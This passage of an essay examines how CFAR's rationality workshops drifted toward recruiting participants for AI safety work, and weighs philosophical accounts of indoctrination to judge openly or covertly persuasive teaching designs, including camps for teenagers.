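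Salamon had also expected that caring about AI safety would lead instructors to check whether their teaching worked, because they badly needed it to. But nobody could tell whether a class had made AI any safer. Her belief that people failed to take AI risk seriously because of gaps in their reasoning made the problem worse, since a participant who began to take it seriously seemed to be reasoning better. She could look for converts while sincerely believing that she was looking for better thinkers. Ozy Brennan had described nearly the same mistake in 2016, using the example of the imaginary deworming school.

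### Two invented classes

Suppose a program has room for one more class and tries out two. In "Letter from the Future", participants imagine the aftermath of an AI disaster and write a letter home about it. In "Prediction Log", they practise writing down what they expect an experiment to show before they run it. The program alternates the two classes from one workshop to the next and teaches 200 people a year.

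| Out of 100 participants | Letter from the Future | Prediction Log |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about AI safety jobs before going home | 20 | 8 |
| Solve a research problem within three years because of the class | 1 | 4 |

The log is four times as useful for research as the letter. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, the staff would need about 420 people in each class, which would take more than four years of teaching and then a three-year wait for the last group. For the difference in job enquiries, they would need about 130 in each class, or 16 months. In practice, they would drop the log after two or three workshops, once somebody remarked that people seemed to get more out of the letter and everyone agreed.

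Everyone in this example is honest, and each class might do some good. The program would still lose its better class, and seven years later its staff would have no record that could show them the loss.

### Internal double crux

Salamon gives a real example, a technique she developed called internal double crux. It adapts double crux, an exercise for two people who disagree, for one person who is torn between two views. She led many people through a roughly 90-minute version called "internal double crux on AI risk". Participants held a conversation with themselves about whether the danger was real and whether words such as "AI" referred to anything definite. One side spoke for what they had concluded in the abstract, and the other for what they actually expected to happen. They went back and forth until they reached a view both sides could accept.

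The idea came from how good students learn mathematics. They may check a proof in a textbook, find it sound, and still not see why the theorem has to be true, so they keep questioning themselves until they do. Salamon wanted to give people the same experience with other hard claims, and she thought of this as improving their reasoning, not persuading them.

She featured the technique prominently in the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops and in MIRI's summer program, in significant part because it often led people to take AI risk seriously. She later suspected that it had frequently let the more verbal part of a person's mind overpower the rest, even when the verbal part was wrong. She describes a man she calls Bob, who was badly burnt out from earlier work on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that this no longer worried him much. He returned to the work, and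 about a year later he was badly burnt out again.

Bob might have gone back without the session, so his story alone proves little. Salamon says she has a number of similar stories about other people and subjects, but she doesn't say how many, or how many people the exercise helped. One participant who replied to her remembered the class differently. They recalled being told to stay open to either answer, to avoid giving the non-verbal side a silly name, and to let it express itself in its own way. The class had taught them to listen to feelings that were hard to put into words, and they would have been surprised if most people had come away listening to such feelings less.

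Both accounts can be true, because a class can teach people to listen while the teacher's hopes influence which side wins. An exercise that changed people's minds about AI in both directions would fit the participant's description better. Salamon mentions only that it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. A sound exercise would do that if the risk is serious, but a biased one would do it either way.

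The case also shows a gap in the promises of December 2016. Salamon had said that CFAR would avoid methods that became less effective once students understood how they worked. Internal double crux could meet that standard, since participants carried out every step themselves. But they could not see why CFAR gave this exercise such prominence over others it might have taught.

### Making the workshop impressive

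Salamon also says she tried to make the workshops for computer scientists impressive. Much of MIRI's research was secret at the time, so participants could not judge it directly. She reasoned that they could at least see how well the staff thought, and use that to estimate whether the research was likely to be good. She told herself she was showing people true evidence, but admits she had started from wanting them to trust her and the organisations she worked with.

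This affected small decisions. She did not ask naive questions about neural networks. She offered opinions on alignment when she could defend them as correct or as what Yudkowsky probably thought. She often kept her own views to herself when they might look foolish, or when they differed from MIRI's and were probably wrong. She also chose some classes partly because they would make the staff look competent.

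As Salamon notes, much of this is ordinary professional behaviour, and doctors and lawyers do the same. But doctors can usually rely on established knowledge, whereas Salamon had written that nobody yet had opinions on AI safety worth copying. In such a field, a basic question from an instructor may be the most useful thing participants hear. Arthur Milchior, too, had softened an objection at one of these workshops because he hoped MIRI would hire him. Instructors and applicants could therefore hide their doubts from each other, and each would overestimate how much the other agreed.

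### Statements that sound like information

In a separate essay, *Narrative Syncing*, Salamon describes another way the same workshops could mislead people without anyone lying. She uses "narrative syncing" to mean making statements mainly to get a group to think or talk alike. For example, "The sand is lava" sets a rule for a children's game and "We don't shout around here" sets one for a household, whereas "It will probably rain tomorrow" is a claim about the world. She objects to narrative syncing only when people mistake it for information.

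Her example is Alec, a composite of several participants, who asks which career to choose if he wants to help with AI risk. In one version of the conversation, she tells him truthfully that her ideas are confused, that a few groups are hiring, and that no ready-made career is sure to help. Alec becomes frustrated and wonders aloud why he signed up. In another, she tells him to study machine learning and then apply to AI safety organisations. He is satisfied, but she feels vaguely contaminated.

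She later decided that Alec had been asking which careers would make her and her colleagues regard him as one of them, rather than what would help. If she had noticed at the time, she would have told him that the group tried not to have an approved answer and wanted people to work out their own. She would then have offered her current thinking, with a warning that it might change and that others disagreed. Such a reply also sets a rule for the group, as she points out, but does so openly.

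Salamon sees two kinds of damage when a group rule is mistaken for a fact. People change their beliefs because of something that was never evidence. They also stop voicing disagreement, because contradicting "what we think here" is rude in a way that contradicting a prediction is not. A commenter on *Narrative Syncing* suggested recognising such statements by noticing whether there is pressure not to disagree with them.

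One reader doubted that the confusion matters much, because a newcomer who asks a club for the board game go how to improve will get the same advice whether he wants to win or only to fit in. That is a fair point about go, where a player who follows bad advice starts losing within weeks, but Alec might follow bad advice for ten years before he had any sign of it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says CFAR's earlier events often helped him but could also harm people's thinking. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), he argues that people who copy an opinion from others in their group do not get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they cannot revise it properly when the evidence changes. They also have less reason to look for evidence, since they will defer anyway, and the group counts the same evidence several times.

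The double counting can be large. Suppose a newcomer gives MIRI's approach a 10 percent chance of working and thinks each informed opinion in its favour should double the odds. Ten people at a workshop then speak well of it. The newcomer's estimate should rise to about 99 percent if all ten reached that view independently, but to only 18 percent if nine of them took it from the tenth. The newcomer usually can't tell which happened, and the nine may not know either.

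Benson-Tilsen adds that people who defer may copy beliefs that a leader only pretends to hold in front of outsiders. This makes Salamon's efforts to look impressive a more serious problem, because participants could have adopted a confidence that she did not feel. He accepts that deference often makes sense, and *The problem of graceful deference* acknowledges that people have to rely on others for most important questions. He complained that CFAR did not sufficiently treat newcomers as authors of the group's story about itself.

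### What colleagues and readers replied

The fullest reply to *Comment reply* came from someone who had seen CFAR's European workshops closely and worried that people would remember the essay as "how CFAR failed". This commenter thought CFAR had got quite far, with teaching that was sometimes impressively good and a "heroic effort to keep good epistemics, which often succeeded". The commenter also valued the balance of the curriculum, since a person's errors can cancel out. For example, underestimating how long projects take makes people too eager to start them, while caring too little about distant rewards makes them too reluctant. Someone with both faults may choose fairly well, and a class that corrects only one can leave that person worse off.

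If that is right, choosing classes for how persuasive they are can do harm even when every class is sound. The commenter had a related worry that effective altruism outreach events might borrow only the parts of CFAR's curriculum that help deliberate reasoning overrule intuition. Salamon feared that internal double crux had also helped deliberate reasoning overrule intuition.

The same commenter suspected that CFAR's surroundings were part of the problem. Teachers of rationality need quick and honest feedback, and AI safety has even less of it than rationality teaching does. The commenter also argued that the San Francisco Bay Area is the best place in the world for spreading ideas, seeking influence and raising money for persuasion. People there might benefit from rationality training more than most, but the area may be a poor place to invent such training. This adds a cause to Salamon's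 account and is compatible with it, although these surroundings would have posed less of a risk to a school with no interest in recruiting.

A former employee pointed out that some of CFAR's training might take ten years to show results, and that people who appear to progress quickly may be misleading their teachers. CFAR would have had that problem even if nobody there had cared about AI. Salamon makes a similar point when comparing CFAR with the self-help movement, and she lists other motives that distort teaching, such as participants' wish to belong and instructors' wish to seem wise. The recruiting aim was therefore one of several pressures on the teaching. It was probably a strong one, because Salamon thought human survival depended on it and most of CFAR's donations came from people who cared about AI risk.

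Another reader thought that any camp which mixed rationality with AI safety would fall into the same trap, and compared the mixture to oxygen and hydrogen. Salamon disagreed. Programs that helped MIRI's researchers had sometimes given honest feedback, because a researcher who is stuck on a problem either gets unstuck or doesn't. She mentions Focusing, a method devised by the philosopher Eugene Gendlin, in which people attend to a vague sense that something is off until they can say what it is. CFAR's version for researchers gained standing partly because it sometimes led to concrete progress. Edward Kmett, the functional programmer who worked with MIRI, got a small breakthrough on a problem that had held him up for a while when he tried the class, according to Salamon's comment on *What’s going on at CFAR?*

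These few successes suggest that the harm came less from AI as a subject than from what the staff counted as success. But they are not a trial, and she does not report how many researchers tried the class and stayed stuck. A program that taught working researchers and judged itself by their results would be somewhat protected from the drift she describes, though it would have to stop counting how many people it recruited.

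CFAR taught participants to imagine a plan going wrong before they began it. When a reader asked whether CFAR had done this with its own plans, Salamon answered that it had considered running out of money and running failed workshops but not, as far as she could remember, failing at its long-term goals. Two years before CFAR was founded, Yudkowsky had warned about schools that spread without evidence.

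### The workshops since 2025

CFAR started again with an experimental mini-workshop in Berkeley in June 2025. In the invitation, CFAR said its staff would treat people as "organic wholes" and try not to trample on them with rationality practices. The full workshops, which began that November, differ from the earlier ones in several ways that respond to the retrospective, starting with the decision not to recruit for AI safety.

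Salamon now describes the workshop as something like a convention for rationality hobbyists, with visitors from many philosophical schools. Yudkowsky's writing remains an important source, but the staff have added ideas from the physicist David Deutsch on learning from refuted guesses, the architect Christopher Alexander on how parts fit into wholes, and the economist Friedrich Hayek on knowledge that no single person holds. They also invite guests to bring their own ideas. Drawing on several traditions makes it harder for one view to become what everyone at the workshop has to accept, provided the staff are willing to hear a guest say that the staff's own tradition is wrong.

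The instructors also try to claim less authority. In *What's going on at CFAR?* Salamon says they differ from guests only in having spent time testing and refining particular classes. She wants guests to try a habit because it makes sense to them, not because of a staff member's charisma or a promise that it will somehow help with AI. She wants CFAR to be unusually low on charisma, and says a co-founder's more forceful way of talking is a detail to sort out before he returns to teach.

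She has also tried to drop the sense of emergency about AI that she used to bring to the workshops. All the instructors work part-time, so they have lives and incomes outside CFAR and can more easily admit that a class, or the whole organisation, isn't working. Part-time work also brings CFAR closer to the safeguard Yudkowsky proposed.

These changes cost CFAR money. It no longer asks people to donate on the grounds that it will help with AI risk, and it no longer sells workshops as a way to become a better effective altruist. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and at the end of 2025 CFAR expected to lose roughly $130,600 on four workshops in 2026. It had enough money left for about four months. A school this short of money may be newly tempted to keep the classes that paying guests like.

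Roughly two-thirds of the content of CFAR's new workshops is old, including Goal Factoring, Double Crux and Focusing. Internal double crux is not included. Salamon writes in *More details on CFAR’s new workshops* (2025) that it is often harmful, and that CFAR stopped teaching it at mainline workshops shortly before the 2020 pause. Most of the new third concerns what she calls "who-ness", the pride, energy and sense of authorship that people bring to what they do. She writes that many people have more energy for a project after somebody notices a detail of it that they cared about.

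She admits that she has no technical definition of who-ness, which will make it hard to tell whether a class has improved anyone's. One of the new classes, however, has a built-in check. It covers question substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Participants write down the shortcuts they are using to judge one another, then talk to the person and find out within minutes whether they were right. The result doesn't depend on whether they liked the class.

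A reader asked why CFAR had kept the old format instead of trying weekly courses, individual coaching or clearly measurable experiments. Salamon replied that people take about two days to settle in and talk freely, so a workshop of four and a half days leaves about two days of good conversation. She also thinks people learn by watching others learn. Andrew Critch, a SPARC organiser, once spent hours trying to teach her his techniques one to one, but she understood them only after an hour of watching him teach a class. These are reasonable grounds for teaching in groups, but they don't explain why CFAR could not also measure the results.

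### What the new workshops have achieved

Salamon was relieved by what she saw in November 2025. One instructor told her about liking the participants for the first time "instead of feeling at war". The staff enjoyed reading the exit surveys, which used to upset them. The most popular activity was Questing, which lasted three and a half hours. One person worked on anything they chose for about ten minutes while a partner helped as directed, and then they swapped. Similar activities at the old workshops had left many people feeling hurried or even attacked.

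All of this is evidence that the workshop was kinder, which matters for its own sake. But friendliness and survey scores are quick signs, like the ones that misled CFAR before. Staff who are looking for a relaxed workshop will tend to keep whatever relaxes people, and could again mistake relaxation for better thinking. Salamon knows that the problem remains, and in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* she lists among her unsolved puzzles how to give people enough contact with reality while they experiment with their minds. She admires the Burning Man festival in Nevada for providing this contact, because people there may be trying out new identities but also have to repair an electronic sculpture in a desert windstorm, and can see whether it works.

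She also suspects that the old workshops subtly damaged some people's skills, outlook or tastes in ways that neither they nor the staff could easily trace. She expects some of this harm to continue and hopes only to make it rarer. She says Benson-Tilsen is still mostly pessimistic about the new plans.

The most useful report from a guest is *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, published in February 2026. The author mentions no attempt to interest anyone in AI safety, which mildly supports CFAR's claim that it has stopped recruiting. The classes varied a great deal, and the author could not follow some of the "theory-heavy or ideology-heavy" ones. An instructor had said they were not optimistic about teaching someone 19 skills from scratch, but hoped to find people who had 17 and teach them the other two. The author felt they had gained about two skills from the workshop but, after a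 day of flights from Australia, was unsure whether the trip had been worth it overall.

The 20 hours of research time that the author saved are closer to what Salamon wanted to measure than any survey score is, though no particular technique clearly accounts for them. In the comments, the author suggested comparing workshop guests with people who had attended an ordinary rationalist gathering, to separate the effect of the classes from the effect of being in good company.

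CFAR does not appear to have made that comparison. On 3 December 2026, Davis Kingsley and pregreene again described the coming workshop as a small convention for hobbyists, with classes in the first half and time to practise what was taught in the second. By next March, the first participants in the restarted program will have been home for sixteen months, longer than CFAR waited before sending its follow-up survey in 2015.

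## When does teaching people to think become indoctrination?

Some critics accuse the programs not only of bait-and-switch but also of indoctrination, meaning teaching that leaves people holding a belief regardless of evidence or argument. Philosophers of education have tried since the 1960s to work out how to recognise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2008), they have tried to identify it by the teacher's intention, the method, the content, the outcome, or some combination of these. They mostly argued from the ordinary use of the word, and never agreed on where legitimate teaching ends.

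### Intention, method, content and outcome

John White, a British philosopher of education, thinks indoctrination requires an intention to stop people reflecting on ideas they take for granted. *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines* (Dahlbeck, 2021) explains that White usually attributes this intention to the policymakers who run a school system, and that an ordinary teacher may be as much a victim as the students. By this standard, an instructor who hopes that students will take up AI safety is not yet indoctrinating anyone, because wanting people to reach a conclusion is different from wanting them not to think about it. But teachers can close minds without meaning to. *Another Look At Indoctrination* (Casement, 1983) argued that intention is not a necessary feature of indoctrination, and that the debate had neglected the learner's experience. If CFAR's classes drifted toward persuasion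 without anyone deciding that they should, as Salamon believes, White's definition would not count this as indoctrination, however badly the students came to think.

Michael Hand, in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, identifies indoctrination by its method. He thinks people indoctrinate others when they "bully, seduce or cajole" them into a belief instead of giving them relevant evidence and argument. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena object that flagrant indoctrinators often teach plenty of arguments, including standard rebuttals of heresy, and that some of their victims came voluntarily. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, describes students who learn that God exists, along with arguments for the belief and replies to the usual challenges. They can defend the belief well, yet most people would still call them indoctrinated. So the fact that a workshop teaches with plenty of reasoning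 and that people chose to attend doesn't show that it isn't indoctrinating them.

Other philosophers thought that people could be indoctrinated only with doctrines, such as political or religious creeds. I. M. M. Gregory and R. G. Woods defended this view in the collection *Concepts of indoctrination*, which also includes White's reply. The view explains why nobody complains about lessons on Pythagoras. Beddor (2023) answers it with an imaginary Darwinist re-education centre. Inmates recite *The Origin of Species* every morning, loudspeakers play *The Descent of Man* at night, and anyone who raises a doubt has to scrub the latrines. After two years they leave as fervent believers in evolution. The centre is plainly indoctrinating people even though the theory is sound science, so it would not help defenders of the programs to show that AI risk is a technical question and not an ideology.

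Callan and Arena judge indoctrination by its outcome. In their definition, people hold a belief closed-mindedly when excessive emotional attachment to it makes them "unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons" for a contrary one. Harvey Siegel, who writes on critical thinking as an aim of education, compares the result to a straitjacket whose wearer is too sedated to notice it. But outcomes depend partly on luck. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, points out that judging only by results ignores what a teacher intended or risked, so a reckless teacher with stubborn students would escape blame. Ranalli adds that some closed-mindedness looks harmless, such as refusing to take a flat-earth theory seriously. Someone deciding whether to attend a workshop also can't use this test, because the outcome isn't known yet.

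Rebecca Taylor's account fits a residential workshop better than these do. In *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017), she argues that several people with authority can together produce or reinforce closed-mindedness, even if none of them does it alone. On her account, indoctrination requires that students end up closed-minded and that their teachers have more authority than they do. At a CFAR workshop, a class, a dinner conversation with an instructor and a meeting with an alumnus who works at MIRI might each be reasonable, yet together leave a participant unable to consider that all three were wrong.

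Not everyone thinks these definitions help. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel argues that no neutral criterion can settle disputes over what counts as indoctrination, because people learn to reason partly through processes that nobody could subject to reason, such as admiration and habit. She went into philosophy after a college course, and suspects she was moved more by being impressed with Socrates than by any argument for the examined life. In *Liberal indoctrination and the problem of community* (1997), Harvey claims that even an education in critical thinking indoctrinates students into a style of forming beliefs. Rationality training is a good example, since its graduates often learned from people they admired to put probabilities on their opinions.

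Hand replies in *Does indoctrination still matter?* (2025) that indoctrination remains a distinctive vice of teaching, and rejects the objections that it is impossible, unavoidable or desirable. Pavel and Harvey are probably right that no school can avoid shaping its students by means other than argument. But a school can do more or less of this, and we can compare two designs without a perfect definition of indoctrination.

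### When a teacher may argue for a contested view

Hand distinguishes directive teaching, where the teacher tries to persuade students that a claim is true or false, from nondirective teaching, where the teacher only presents the arguments on each side. He allows directive teaching when the evidence is decisive. When the evidence is inconclusive, he thinks it can't reliably bring students to one answer by itself, so a teacher who reliably gets agreement must also be using manipulation or emotional pressure.

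By that standard, teaching about AI catastrophe should be nondirective, since superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about the risk after months of argument in 2022. Hand's reasoning also suggests that if nearly everyone leaves a class convinced of a claim that well-informed people dispute, something besides the evidence probably helped convince them.

Hand accepts a good deal of steering when a question is settled. A mathematics teacher can guide pupils through a problem without giving them the answer, and the question only has to feel open to the pupils. Salamon's session on whether AI risk was real also felt open to participants, and she featured it largely because they tended to reach the same conclusion. Hand's defence of the mathematics teacher would not apply to her session, because whether AI risk was real was not settled.

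Tillson thinks Hand's argument proves too much. Reasonable people hold contested views because of arguments, so a teacher could use those arguments to persuade a student without bypassing the student's reason. Tillson still thinks teachers should not do this, because they would give students more confidence than the evidence supports and shut down alternatives that might be true.

Tillson is stricter about what he calls momentous propositions, where being misinformed is very harmful. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns that he has lung cancer and asks why nobody warned him, and the doctor replies, "you never asked". Tillson concludes that people who know something momentous have a duty to tell others. Many people who teach about AI risk must feel they are in that doctor's position. But the doctor knew that smoking causes cancer,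 and Tillson wants the relevant experts to agree on a claim before anyone teaches it as known.

No such agreement exists on how likely an AI catastrophe is. But an instructor can plainly state the fact that many experts put the chance at several percent, and Tillson's argument even gives the instructor a reason to volunteer it. The instructor would go too far by pressing students to adopt a particular estimate or to build a career on it.

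Warnick and Smith, who criticise Hand's rule as too rigid, propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher openly endorses a position, gives the reasons for it, and tells students to "think carefully about why we might be wrong". This would suit a workshop whose staff care about AI and say so. Tillson worries that it can grow into a campaign centred on the teacher's opinion. He also notes that a teacher can convey a lot by nodding at one answer, raising an eyebrow at another, or letting a weak claim pass because it supports the teacher's side. At a CFAR workshop, a dozen staff and volunteers who shared an opinion could do this throughout the day and evening.

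### Three practical tests

In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon promises to do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known." This promise can serve as a test for any program. It resembles a principle for politics in Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. People who plan a revolt, for example, cannot say so in advance.

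Salamon's version of this publicity test is stricter, because a method fails if it works even slightly less well when used openly. Taken literally, the test would rule out some good teaching. An exercise that tricks students into overconfidence and then shows them their mistake works badly on anyone who expects the trick. Staff can keep to the spirit of the test by warning everyone on the first evening that some exercises contain traps.

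Kant also saw that although failing the publicity test shows a plan is unjust, passing it does not show the plan is just. A ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan because nobody can stop him. Similarly, an instructor whom students greatly admire can say "I would like to recruit you" without losing any influence over them. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a program is honest, but weak evidence that its methods are fair.

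The symmetry test is to imagine the same program serving a different cause. Suppose a church runs a free ten-day camp on clear thinking for gifted teenagers. The classes cover logic, probability and cognitive biases, but not religion. Several instructors are missionaries who value the long talks after dinner most, and the church tells its donors that alumni have joined its seminaries. A secular parent who would object to this camp should also object to one with the same design that serves AI safety. Pavel observes that closed-minded devotion raises suspicion when its object is a religion but not when it is liberty, and the symmetry test is useful mainly because it exposes this double standard.

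Informed people still disagree about AI risk, so a defender can't set it apart from other causes just by saying it is real. Any group that recruits, including the church, can say the same about its own cause. The defense would work if the matter were settled, since nobody demands that a course on smoking treat tobacco companies' arguments as equal to doctors'.

The dissent test is how a program treats a graduate who has learned the techniques, thought hard about AI and concluded that the danger is small. Salamon promised in 2016 to let students' thoughts and values develop "regardless of which “side” this may lead to them supporting". A program that means this would count such a graduate as a success, invite them back to teach, and include them in its reports to donors. It would also count someone who joined MIRI mainly to please an instructor as a failure.

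The test matters especially for programs that teach about bias. In *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022), Ranalli traces indoctrination to "epistemically insulating content", which includes warnings that it is wrong or irrational to take alternatives seriously. Defenders of the indirect route believe that people dismiss AI risk because of scope insensitivity or because it sounds absurd. Some people surely do, and students should know about both errors. But if a course always attributes disagreement to these errors, a student who hears a good objection will look for bias in the person who raised it instead of answering it.

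### Three designs compared

Suppose the same staff run three workshops for adults, each four and a half days long, and hope that some participants will take up AI safety. The first is a general course on thinking, advertised without any mention of that hope. The second is the same course, but the advertisement states the hope. The third is openly about AI risk, and the staff use it to find people to hire.

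| Standard | General, aim unstated | General, aim stated | Open recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to prevent reflection | Doubtful, since guests cannot question an aim they don't know about | Pass | Pass |
| Method | Depends on the classes | Depends on the classes | Depends on the classes, and hopes of a job add pressure |
| Content | Pass, with no classes on AI | Pass, if staff present their view of AI as their own | Doubtful, since much of the course is about contested claims |
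| Outcome | Known only later | Known only later | Known only later |
| Publicity | Fail, if disclosure would weaken the recruiting | Pass on the aim, uncertain on the classes | Pass on the aim, uncertain on the classes |
| Symmetry | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Dissent | Hard for outsiders to check | Depends on whom staff count as successes | Fail, if staff count only recruits |

The content criterion and the publicity test lead to nearly opposite conclusions. A critic who read only the timetables would approve of the workshop with the hidden aim and suspect the one that is open about everything. Publicity deserves more weight here, because adults who know that a course is about AI risk can read opposing arguments beforehand and discount what they hear.

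Stating the aim makes the general workshop better on intention, publicity and symmetry, but doesn't change its methods. A workshop could advertise, "We hope some of you will work on AI safety," and still draw every example of a reasoning error from people who laughed at AI risk. Sessions might run late, and on the last night guests might tell the group what they now plan to do with their lives. Nobody would have lied to them, but they may still go home feeling that doubt about AI is a symptom of poor thinking, having made a public commitment while they were tired. Staff who judge classes by how many guests become interested in AI could end up with this program without planning it, whether or not the advertisement mentions AI. The lawyer who opposed CFAR's new focus in 2016 welcomed its honesty but warned that "transparency alone won't be enough".

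The open workshop's failure on dissent is less serious than it looks, because employers normally count the people they hire, and doing so doesn't make a job fair indoctrination. Counting hires becomes a problem when the employer also claims to teach people to judge the case for AI risk, as MIRI's workshops for computer scientists did to some extent. A guest who considers the case and politely rejects it has done what the teacher asked but disappointed the recruiter, and the same person may hold both roles.

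### Younger students

Very young children have to believe much of what teachers tell them, because they can't yet weigh evidence. Siegel does not call this indoctrination, as long as the teacher also encourages them to question everything later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, older students can compare a teacher's claims with other opinions and ask for reasons. The students at SPARC and ESPR are easily old enough to do this, so their instructors could not excuse one-sided teaching about AI by saying they were too young for a debate.

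Age also raises the standard because it widens the gap in authority, which is part of Taylor's definition. Hand thinks schoolteachers and their pupils are never equals in knowledge, and a 16-year-old talking to a professional AI researcher is further from equality than most adult guests at a workshop. Pavel doubts that college students can judge, even after a semester, why their professor assigned some philosophers and left out others. Teenagers at a ten-day camp have even less chance of working out why the staff spent an afternoon on AI rather than pandemics.

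A general rationality camp that doesn't state its aim is therefore worse for teenagers than for adults, and with teenagers, being open about the aim does less to make up for weak teaching methods. If staff hope that students will go into AI safety, they should also tell the parents, in words an outsider would understand. They should teach the subject without steering students towards a conclusion, preferably with a well-informed sceptic among the instructors. A camp that openly recruited 16-year-olds for AI safety work would pass the publicity test, but many of its students would hear only one side from the first experts they had ever met.

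One can object that this is condescending. Students who compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad may follow an argument about AI better than their parents do, and at 17 many of them are already choosing what to study at university. That is a good reason to teach them about AI risk, including the strongest arguments on both sides, but a weaker reason to recruit them, since a student convinced at 17 can still apply for a job at 21.
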